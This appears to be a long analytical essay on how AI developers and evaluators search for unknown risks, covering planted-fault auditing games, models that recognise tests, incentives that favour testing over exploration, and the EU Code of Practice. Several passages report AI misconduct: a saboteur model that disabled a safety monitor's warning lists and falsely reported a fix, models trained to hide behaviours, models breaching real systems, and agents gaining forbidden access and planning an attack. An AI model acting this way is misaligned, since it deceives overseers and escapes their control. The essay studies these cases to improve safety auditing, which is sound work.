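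Ecologists use this method to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing. He ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images, and counted each distinct path through the program's code as a species.

After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had come up exactly once, so the chance had fallen to about 8 in ten million.

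No input crashed the program all week. An input that exposed a new flaw would have counted as a new species, so the chance of finding a new flaw was at most the chance of finding any new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the same upper bound for any campaign that has exposed no error. Böhme presents this as an answer to earlier researchers who argued that a fuzzer that finds nothing justifies no confidence, however long it runs.

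An AI team could copy the method by sorting all of a model's behaviour, harmless as well as harmful, into types. If new types have become rare, new harmful types must be at least as rare.

This works only for things the searchers are able to try. Böhme's figures cover the inputs his fuzzer could generate from the files he gave it. If all six testers write in English, their log is no basis for estimating what the model does in Tagalog.

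Forecasts can also be less accurate when a search uses what it finds to decide where to look next, as a nurse does when following up a worrying answer. Ten minutes into the run, a related formula predicted that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute. It had reached 83.3%, because it builds on inputs that have already reached new code. Estimates of the total number of paths also changed over time. Böhme's formula implies about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and 5,200 at 24 hours, and his estimate after a week was 5,408.

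The estimate is also less reliable for AI because people have to decide whether two conversations show the same type of behaviour, whereas software tools can record exactly which path an input followed. If the exploring team files everything under four broad headings, no heading will have just one entry, and the estimate will be zero.

Even a perfect estimate would measure only how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm it does. A behaviour that arises in one conversation in ten million hardly affects the estimate, even if the model helps somebody start an epidemic in that conversation.

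### Planted problems

A more direct way to measure search power is to hide a problem and see whether the searchers find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this in 2025 as the auditing game, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One team trains a model to have a fault, and other teams investigate the model without being told what the fault is. In the 2025 game, the fault was a hidden objective that involved reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected it.

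Three out of four is a power of 75%, so a null result would lower a prior of 30% to about 10%. But four teams are too few to estimate the power reliably. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%, so the probability after a null result could be anything from 26% to less than 1%.

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play instead. One agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. A second agent, built to look broadly for unspecified bad behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the first agent on the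 same game it used for testing, which may have made the results unrepresentative.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the largest of these exercises. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The table combines some of the success rates with Bayes' rule.

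| Search | Success rate | A prior of 30% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, models that withhold information to protect animals | 94% | 3% |
| Chat plus the best extra tool, all models | 58% | 15% |
| Chat only, all models | 36% | 22% |
| Chat only, models that defer to mistaken users | 27% | 24% |
| Average over all tools, hardest training method | 22% | 25% |
| Chat only, one version of a model hostile to AI regulation | 6% | 29% |

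With the same tools, the investigator was almost certain to find one behaviour and to miss another. If it found nothing, that would be strong evidence that a model had no hidden concern for animals, but practically no evidence about its views on regulation. A tool that reads the model's internal activity raised the success rate for the behaviour in the last row from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

One of the extra tools made the search slightly less successful overall by directing it at familiar dangers. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries of results from Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds conversations based on starting instructions. The standard instructions are mostly about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. With the summaries, the investigator's successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that defer to users, but fell from 60 to 37 on models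 concerned about animals. In runs where it read the summaries, the investigator asked the model about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it used its questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. A developer could narrow its exploring team's search in the same way by briefing the team on the tracked categories.

The investigators also failed to recognise some of what they saw. One model grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this plainly, but the investigator attributed it to sycophancy. A search's ability to find new risks therefore depends on interpretation as well as coverage, which is one reason to include a nurse on the team and not just add more hours of conversation.

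AuditBench makes the search easier than a real one in some respects. The investigator knows that each model has a hidden behavior, and it can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real team doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and somebody has to follow up each suspicion.

Treutlein and colleagues dealt with this by mixing two harmless versions of a Claude model with three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work. One of the three, when asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the lists of warning signs the monitor was meant to look for and reported that it had fixed the problem. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge all five models from the automated agent's output. He classified all five correctly, giving each sabotaging model a more than 97% chance of being a saboteur and each harmless model less than 50%.

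On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually scored individual transcripts correctly, but its averages and summary obscured a few incriminating transcripts among thousands of others. Bowman found those few by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. If Anthropic had skipped this reading to save two hours of his time, the same tests would have been far less likely to expose a saboteur.

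Three out of three is also a small sample. A search with only 37% power would succeed three times in a row one time in twenty. The saboteurs were easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtle underperformance, which looks like honest error, would be much harder to catch.

### How planted problems differ from real ones

Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that arises by itself may be spread more widely. All 14 behaviours also came from people who could describe them. Finding them shows that a team can find problems new to the team, which is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for finding problems new to everyone. A varied set of faults, planted by people from outside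 the searchers' own field, would be a better stand-in than 14 variations on sabotage.

Later in 2026, after its models breached real systems during evaluations, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. The miss doesn't contradict the result from January, which concerned models that set out to sabotage Anthropic. But it shows that a search can find every planted problem of one kind and still be likely to miss a real problem of another kind.

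### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well because it can tell that it is being tested, all the methods above overestimate search power. Barnett and Thiergart argue that honeypots, in which testers give a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved, can expose misalignment but "never provide robust evidence of alignment."

By Bayes' rule, a honeypot that would catch some misaligned models provides some evidence against misalignment when it catches nothing, but there is a limit to how much evidence honeypots can provide. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is misaligned, and that half of all misaligned models would recognise any of the current honeypots and behave. At best, these honeypots would catch the other half. If they caught nothing, the chance of misalignment would fall to about 18%, and adding more honeypots like them would not lower it further. To get below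 18%, the testers would have to make their tests harder to recognise or find another source of evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its behaviour in real use.

METR and Anthropic have disagreed about how much a null result shows. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) covers the risk that the model's own actions might contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals. The first claim is a null result and the second is about search power, which correspond to the parts of Bayes' rule. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the first claim but was uncertain about the second. Its main disagreement was over the assessment's sensitivity, particularly because the model might have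 recognised the tests.

METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed but that had come to light elsewhere. Misses like these can give a rough measure of search power. If a second team finds ten problems without knowing the first team's results, and the first team had already found seven of them, the first team's power is about 70% for problems like those ten. The estimate will be too high if both teams tend to miss the same problems.

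METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That null result covers far more trials than any audit can run, and because most users aren't testing the model, it is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. But public use can reveal only harms that somebody notices and connects with the model, and it comes too late to prevent the first ones.

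### Credit for an empty notebook

Searches that find nothing tend to go unpublished, because researchers and journals prefer striking findings. This publication bias makes search power harder to estimate, since the published record includes the searches that succeeded but not the number that failed. It also wastes effort, because another team may spend two weeks repeating a search that has already been done.

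Some scientific journals try to reduce the bias with registered reports. Reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. A team searching for new risks has no hypothesis to register, but it could register its plan. The developer would approve the testers, hours and methods in advance and commit to publishing the outcome. The team could then earn credit for carrying out a good plan well, including in decisions about pay and promotion.

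Registering a weak search doesn't make it stronger. Six people who chat with a model for an afternoon and find no risks have shown almost nothing, even if they registered their plan and published everything. A report on an empty search therefore needs enough detail for readers to judge how likely the search was to find a risk if there was one. The exploring team's report might look like this:

| Item | What the exploring team reports |
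|---|---|
| Hours | 480 hours by six testers over ten working days |
| Skills | Nursing, fraud investigation, teaching, law and two software engineers; nobody trained in child protection |
| Access | The release version with its safeguards on; no access to its reasoning or internal activity |
| Areas covered | Health, money, schoolwork and legal advice, in English; few conversations over two hours |
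| Search power | Found five of eight faults that a colleague had planted in copies of the model |
| Stopping rule | Ten days, fixed in advance; the team would have continued if a serious lead had been open |

The first four items let a reader identify kinds of problem that the team had little chance of finding, such as signs of grooming that only a child-protection specialist would recognise. The stopping rule shows whether anyone ended the search just as it was making progress. The planted faults provide an estimate of d. Finding five out of eight gives a power of 63%, which would lower a prior of 30% to 14%. The interval for the power is 24% to 91%, so the updated probability could be anywhere from about 4% to 24%. That range is wide, but without the planted faults the reader would have no basis for any range. Planting them would require some computing time and a few days of a colleague's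 work, and the colleague could use the same altered copies to test other teams.

Anthropic publishes several of these items, though not in one place. Its report on Opus 4.6 contains the null result, and METR's review offers an outside opinion on how far to trust it. Treutlein and colleagues give the hours, the number of transcripts and a measured success rate. However, METR criticised the risk report for not indicating, even roughly, what kind or amount of misbehaviour would have counted against its conclusion. The measured success rate also comes from a different model, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from saboteurs that made no effort to hide. Readers therefore have no figure to put in the formula for how likely the assessment was to catch a dangerous goal that Opus 4.6 was concealing.

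## Incentives that favour testing over searching

A manager has less to show for a search that finds no new risks, even a well-documented one, than for a virology test score below the threshold. Economists and organisation theorists have long studied imbalances like this, and their work suggests why a developer might search too little even if everyone there wants the model to be safe. There is good evidence that deadlines and outside evaluators' contracts create such pressures in AI, but the evidence for the other pressures is mostly indirect.

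### Pay that follows measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills tested. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went further and passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating.

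The same problem can arise for any worker with two tasks if her employer can measure only one. Suppose a safety tester is content to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how she divides the hours. Her manager can simply ask for 22 hours of virology testing and 18 of exploring. If the manager adds a small bonus for each completed test, the two tasks still take the same effort per hour, but only testing raises her pay, so in the model she stops exploring altogether.

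Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for tasks that compete less directly. In simpler notation, the best bonus for an hour of testing is v − kw, where v is the value of another hour of testing, w is the value of another hour of exploring, and k is the number of hours of exploring that each extra hour of testing displaces. The bonus should be smaller if scores are noisy and the worker dislikes risk. At the best split of a budget, another hour of testing is worth the same as another hour of exploring, so if each hour of testing displaces one hour of exploring, the bonus should be zero.

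Their strongest result, that a flat wage is best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, assumes that the job is worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured task. In safety work, testing alone still averts harm, so that assumption doesn't hold. In the earlier worked example, the best split of 100 weeks averts 117 units of harm, while testing alone can never avert more than 100, however hard a bonus makes people work. With only 20 weeks, all the time should go to testing even without a bonus. A bonus that got 30 weeks' worth of testing done in that time would raise the harm averted from 63 units to 78. Rewarding tests is therefore a bigger mistake for a well-funded developer than for a small evaluator.

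There is little public evidence on how AI developers pay or promote their safety staff. System cards make test results far more visible than exploratory work, so praise and promotion could draw staff towards testing just as a bonus would. But people also do unmeasured work because it interests them. Betley's team, for example, found emergent misalignment by asking idle questions that nobody had paid them to ask.

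### Returns that come sooner

An organisation can favour familiar work even if it pays everyone a flat salary. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) contrasts exploitation, or refining what an organisation already does, with exploration, or trying something new. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often benefit a different part of the organisation. A virologist who improves a test question can see the effect at the next release, whereas the exploring team's best discovery may not be useful until another team tests for it a year later.

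As the company gets better at virology testing, each additional hour of testing produces more. This makes its next hire more likely to be a virologist, which improves its testing further. March warns that an organisation can become so good at an inferior activity that it never switches to a better one. He also describes the opposite failure, in which an organisation explores constantly but develops none of its ideas.

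March simulated part of this process. In the simulation, fifty people and their organisation each hold beliefs about a world with 30 features. The organisation updates its official view by learning from members who know more than it does, while the members gradually adopt that view. If they adopt it quickly, the organisation usually ends up knowing less, because it can learn only from people who disagree with it. Similarly, a developer that drills a newly hired nurse in the tracked categories may lose some of the knowledge it hired the nurse for.

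Research fields may have the same tendency. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a short list of open problems in an area may mean only that researchers haven't explored it enough to state the problems clearly. Researchers writing their next grant application can find plenty of precise questions about a well-studied threat but almost none about an unstudied one.

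Some actions by AI organisations fit March's account. AISI has built increasingly hard cyber tests since 2023, and OpenAI dropped its plan for a workstream on unknown risks. But both decisions would also make sense if the listed threats are the worst ones, so they are weak evidence of bias.

March also summarises an older idea that organisations tend to search for alternatives when the best one they know falls below a target, and to search less when it is just above. Safety thresholds can act as such targets, so a developer whose model stays just on the safe side of one may feel little need to look further. Events in 2026 fit this pattern. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents in which their systems behaved improperly. If companies search in response to failures,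 they will do much of their searching after harm has occurred.

### The cost of knowing

A developer that finds a serious problem may have to delay a release, warn customers or report to a regulator. An internal memo about the problem could also help a plaintiff prove later that the company knew about it, and a company that doesn't look for problems avoids creating that evidence.

A company's financial incentive to look for hidden problems in a model depends largely on how likely outsiders are to trace the harm back to it. Suppose finding a problem before release would cost the company $50 million in delay, while missing it would cost $300 million if the public later connected the harm to the model. If the chance of that is 10%, missing the problem costs $30 million on average, which is less than the delay. If the chance is 30%, the average cost is $90 million, and the company is better off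 finding it. Neither average includes harm to users that nobody traces to the model, because the company doesn't pay for it.

Courts in many countries can hold a manufacturer responsible for dangers it should have discovered, which makes ignorance less useful as a defence. But this standard is easiest to apply to familiar threats. A developer that never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have a poor defence, while a plaintiff would struggle to show that the developer should have found a risk nobody had described. This liability may therefore encourage testing more than searching.

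Companies also find it hard to avoid knowledge when AI agents write down much of what they do. OpenAI staff were not searching for a new risk when they saw forbidden internet access in May 2026, and the record made the company look worse after the July attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both later published damaging facts about their own models. These disclosures are only modest evidence against the idea that companies always prefer not to know, because both came after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The claim that companies deliberately stay ignorant rests more on reasoning than on evidence, and a company that quietly decided not to look would leave little evidence.

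### Deadlines

A manager can schedule a test of 200 virology questions because the team knows roughly how long it will take. An open-ended search for new risks has no natural end. Each extra day may delay the release, and a discovery may delay it further.

A short deadline also reduces searching more than testing, even if the manager is unbiased. In the worked example, halving the budget from 100 weeks to 50 cuts testing by 15 weeks and searching by 35. A manager who drops the exploring team in a rushed year may be making the best use of the time available.

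Evaluators had short deadlines in 2026. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days before its public release. SecureBio narrowed its work and then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

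Testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* said they now get days to test a model, where they used to get weeks. Several testers often have to share one connection to the model, with capped usage. Costs are also rising. The evaluation company EquiStamp wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws, and found that a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

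Even fixed tests are becoming harder to finish on time. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) says that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, while faster releases leave less time to run them. AISI's answer is a tool that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves time for a team measuring a success rate, but a team searching for new risks has no single estimate to stabilise, so it can't use the same rule to decide when to stop.

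These reports show that time is short for outside evaluation in general, but they don't compare the time lost by testers with the time lost by searchers. Short windows may hurt searching more than testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that problems involving swarms of agents, long tasks or a model's memory are harder to bring out quickly. Four days would leave little time for many of these to develop.

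annawang proposes that developers test each new model for a fixed minimum period before using it internally for anything else, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Similar waits are already under discussion. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model for its own AI research, and that Anthropic committed to 14. Semafor's *View* describes a White House request for access to the most powerful models 30 days before release.

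A fixed wait changes the incentive because stopping the search early no longer brings the release forward. But it doesn't make developers search. The White House request concerns cybersecurity, a listed threat, and Amodei's main aim is to slow the rate at which AI speeds up AI research. A developer could spend all 90 days rerunning its usual tests.

### What outside evaluators agree to

Outsiders may be better placed to search because they don't answer to the manager who sets the release date, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that this access is voluntary and "you have to stay on their good side." In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledges that working with unreleased models and using companies' products without paying for all the computing power encourage a cordial relationship. METR takes no other payment from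 AI companies.

Developers can also control what evaluators publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

These arrangements favour testing partly because testing is easier to write into a contract. For a virology test, the two sides can agree in advance on the model, the questions and what the report will cover. An evaluator searching for a risk nobody has described can't say which records it will need or which engineers it will want to question. If every change of direction requires a new negotiation, the evaluator has a reason to stay with the original plan.

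OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026 show both the problem and some ways around it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the terms. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions. All four claims concern subversion, so Apollo will mainly be testing for a known threat.

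METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI agreed to a narrower assessment centred on its largest training run. METR can set its own priorities within those limits and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, so it will still be searching for new risks, though in a small area. Another group, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which could reveal gaps.

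The publication rules may matter more for unexpected findings than for planned tests. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. An engineer's offhand remark may be the first sign of an unlisted risk, but Apollo would have to do further work before telling the public.

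OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended because the laboratories use their own methods to assess a particular capability. For GPT-5, the areas included deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory experiments. The evaluators could choose how to test, but the subjects were largely fixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was similarly limited to the risk from misaligned agents inside four companies during a single month. Both exercises could reveal new ways a listed harm could occur, but neither was likely to reveal a new category of harm.

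### The rewards for novelty

Academics and journalists face the opposite pressure. A researcher gains more from reporting a surprising new danger than from testing a known one again, and news editors have similar preferences. Outside research may therefore produce too many reports of striking risks and too few careful measurements of how common or harmful those risks are.

The insecure-code experiment is a mild example of novelty bias. Its result inspired headlines about a model that admired Hitler. Schreiber and Goldstein later found that few open models reliably showed the effect, which is at least as useful to a developer but much less exciting. The bias did no harm by encouraging publication of the original result, which was real, but it does harm if researchers get too little credit for the follow-up.

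Companies have their own reason to search for new risks, because they fear a public surprise. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that developers are building testing systems for use throughout a model's development. In November 2026 Anthropic criticised tests that rely on single prompts and refusal rates, and called for tests that follow a whole conversation. Such tests might well catch risks that nobody had listed. But the surprises a company fears most are often repeats of the last scandal, and a test for those checks for a known threat.

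Whether the work is likely to be biased towards testing or searching depends on who does it. Release managers and contracted evaluators have more reason to run agreed tests, while university researchers and reporters have more reason to announce something new. A developer's own researchers feel both pressures if they publish papers and also help with releases.

Outside researchers' enthusiasm for new risks is a poor substitute for searching inside an AI company. Most of them can study only released models, so they couldn't have read the message board on which OpenAI's agents planned their attack. The people who could read it were running a scheduled test. Outsiders' enthusiasm also leaves the company with more weak claims to check.

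### How to pay someone to search

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how an employer should pay someone to try methods that are likely to fail. Suppose a worker has two periods and a familiar method that succeeds 50% of the time. A new method has a 45% chance of succeeding in the first period. If it succeeds, its estimated chance of succeeding again rises to 70%, and if it fails, the worker goes back to the familiar method. Trying the new method first gives an average of 1.04 successes over the two periods, compared with 1 for the familiar method alone.

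An employer who pays for early success pushes workers towards the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed at first. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging new methods tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for later success. A worwho fails early and succeeds later should earn more than one who does the reverse. Long commitments, job security and prompt feedback also help. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also encourages people to stick to familiar methods.

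Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this on 379 people running a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district, but the most profitable strategy was to move to the school and change the recipe and price. The table shows how many people finished in the best location under each form of pay.

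| Pay | Finished in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| The same, with dismissal after a poor first half but a severance payment | 65% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds, with dismissal and no severance | 45% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |

The fixed wage beat ordinary performance pay, as one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, but it wasn't the best option. People on a fixed wage explored a lot, but not very systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful records, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last 10 rounds.

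A lemonade stand is much easier to search than an AI model because players in the game saw their profits after every round. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied a more realistic case in *Incentives and Creativity*. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biologists for five years at a time, usually renews the funding at least once, and is lenient at the first review. The US National Institutes of Health typically funds a defined project for three years and is less lenient.

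Compared with similar scientists who had won early-career prizes, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers and 96% more of the most highly cited ones. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. The institute chose its investigators rather than selecting them at random, and extra money or prestige may explain part of the difference. Still, one would expect more highly cited papers and more flops if the funding encouraged riskier research.

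A discovery researcher's contract should therefore last several years and cover more than one model release. The first review could judge her search by her records and the share of planted faults she found. Planted faults would give her the prompt feedback that Manso recommends and help her manager tell an unlucky researcher from an idle one. Later rewards should depend on whether her findings hold when other people test them and lead to a new threat model or safeguard. Citations would be a poor measure because they would introduce the novelty bias to the company.

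The researcher's contract should also limit how often managers can borrow her for launch tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict side activities most tightly when the main job is hard to measure. If her search ends without a discovery, a guaranteed testing job could serve the same purpose as a severance payment. A developer can offer these terms to its own staff, but an outside evaluator can make little use of them if it has only four days with the model.

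## Legal lists of risks and reused evaluations

A law can require companies to search for new risks, rather than encouraging them through pay and contracts. The EU's AI Act partly does this by requiring companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale harms that those models' capabilities could cause. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes how a company can meet this duty. Its safety and security chapter contains a list of risks and a process for identifying others.

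Signing the code is voluntary. CSET explains that signing reduces a company's paperwork, because regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the Act. The chapter applies to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the code came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported the code, while Meta said it would not sign.

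### Four named risks and a duty to look for others

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Measure 2.1 of the code also requires providers to list other risks that their model might create. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples that they must draw on, including the concentration of power and risks to public mental health, privacy and the environment. They then analyse each risk and decide which are systemic.

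The information companies must use for this includes reports of incidents and near misses, monitoring of released models, and relevant information from the AI Office. The code suggests literature reviews, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with members of the public. Much of this work is reading and listening, which suits a search for unknown knowns.

An appendix lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk and says there may be more. Of these, 14 are abilities, 10 are tendencies and 13 are features of a model's design, release or surroundings. One of the tendencies is "colluding" with other AI systems. A company that worked through the appendix in 2025 therefore had reason to consider whether its own agents might collude, a year before OpenAI's agents organised an attack on a message board. It would still have had to work out where and how its agents might do so.

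The process is narrower than its five broad types of risk suggest. The code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, the first being that it is specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The flattering ChatGPT update could have harmed people's mental health on a large scale, but its flattery didn't come from unusual capability, so a company could have identified the danger and still argued that it wasn't a systemic risk.

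The Act's definition also covers only effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers Betley's team surveyed, so before that experiment a company would have had a good excuse for leaving it off its list. Companies do have a duty to look for other risks, but it is stronger for risks they could have found by diligent reading than for risks that surprise experts.

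### Open-ended testing within each risk

The code does require some exploration of the model itself. Under Measure 3.2, a signatory's evaluations must "include open-ended testing of the model" to look for unexpected behaviours, the limits of its abilities and emergent properties. This testing is compulsory because, under the code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum.

However, signatories do this testing after they have identified their risks, to understand each one better. The code requires them to search for new paths to those harms, for example by exploring what else a model might do in biology or cybersecurity. It doesn't require them to give testers the model without a specific risk in mind, and they can look for new categories of risk without testing the model.

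An unexpected result can still lead to a new entry on the list. If tests, monitoring or incidents raise concerns, the company must consider broadening its assessment, and if it finds a risk unacceptable, it must repeat risk identification. A cybersecurity tester who notices agents adopting one another's goals could therefore start this process. The tester must first recognise that the behaviour is important, and someone must then act on the report, which did not happen at OpenAI in May 2026.

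The rules on who does the testing also favour risks already on the list. Evaluation teams should have expertise in the risk they are assessing, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in a directly relevant field. The nurse on the exploring team would be well suited to evaluate medical advice, but only after the company had decided that medical advice was a systemic risk.

Outside researchers may gain more from the code than the company's own searchers do. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company can't take legal action against them for publishing what they find, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation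 of GPT-5.6 Sol. The access is tied to the risks the company has identified, but an evaluator who can read a model's reasoning can notice other things.

### What a regulator can check

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards. The table shows what this report and the code's other rules allow the office to check.

| Duty | What the AI Office can see | What is hard to judge |
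|---|---|---|
| Assess the four named risks | All relevant results, with the tasks and scoring methods | Whether better prompts would have drawn out more |
| Look for other systemic risks | A description of the process | How hard the company looked |
| Do open-ended testing | The methods, the results and samples of the model's behaviour | Whether testers tried anything unfamiliar |
| Give outsiders access after release | Published criteria for choosing them | Whether there are enough of them |

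The company must also keep records of its key decisions and hand them over on request. An official who doubts that a company looked for other risks can ask who did the work and why they rejected each candidate. But the code sets no minimum time or staff for identifying risks. The report has to describe the resources that evaluation teams received, but not those given to the people who drew up the list. The code also doesn't require anyone to estimate how good the process is at finding risks, so a short list could mean that there were few risks or that nobody looked properly.

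Companies must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. This gives officials a small chance of discovering something by accident themselves. If a strange behaviour appears in 1% of the transcripts, five samples have about a 5% chance of including it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 300 would raise the chance to about 95%.

The public can check much less. Companies must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, a limit on outside scrutiny that CSET criticises. A psychiatrist who suspects that a company never considered delusions has no right to see its list of risks.

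A company could make its list of risks easier to challenge by stating that the list is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to doing this. Its analysis of misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that "threat modeling is sufficient", which a critic could try to refute by describing a path to harm that Anthropic had missed. But this claim is part of a chapter on misalignment, so it does not cover other categories of risk.

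### How OpenAI turned the law into a list

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of several laws. It serves as both the public summary of the company's framework under the EU code and the framework OpenAI publishes under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI describes a "holistic" process for identifying risks, which combines its own research and warning signs with advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. OpenAI says it also takes legal requirements into account.

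This process produced the same four categories that the EU code names. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks follows the code almost word for word. The section on identifying risks doesn't mention any other risks that OpenAI considered, so readers can't tell whether the company searched widely and rejected everything else or considered only the legal list.

OpenAI then tests "the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling", which is confirmatory testing. It also uses expert red teaming, but mainly as further evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI seems more likely to learn of a harm outside the four categories through its incident response plan, which covers a broader range of problems and can draw on reports from monitoring software, employees, users, regulators or the press. These reports help the company respond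 to a new harm, but some will arrive only after people have suffered it.

Even so, the newer legal document sets a far lower threshold for severity than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The legal document covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

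The words "single incident" fit a cyberattack or a poisoning better than a harm that spreads through private conversations. If, over a year, a chatbot persuaded 60 people in different cities not to take their medicine, it isn't clear that this would count as a single incident.

California's fines for violating a framework also discourage companies from making detailed promises to search for new risks. A company that promised six weeks of open-ended exploration and completed only four could be fined, while a rival that promised only to test listed threats could skip exploration without violating its framework.

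### A floor or a ceiling

A legal list of risks can make companies test threats they would otherwise neglect, but it can also give them a reason to stop testing once they have covered the list.

CSET describes the EU code as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current practice. It cites an assessment in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. For the rest, having to address four risks would mean more safety work. Users outside Europe could also benefit, because the most advanced models cost so much to train that companies are unlikely to build separate ones for each market.

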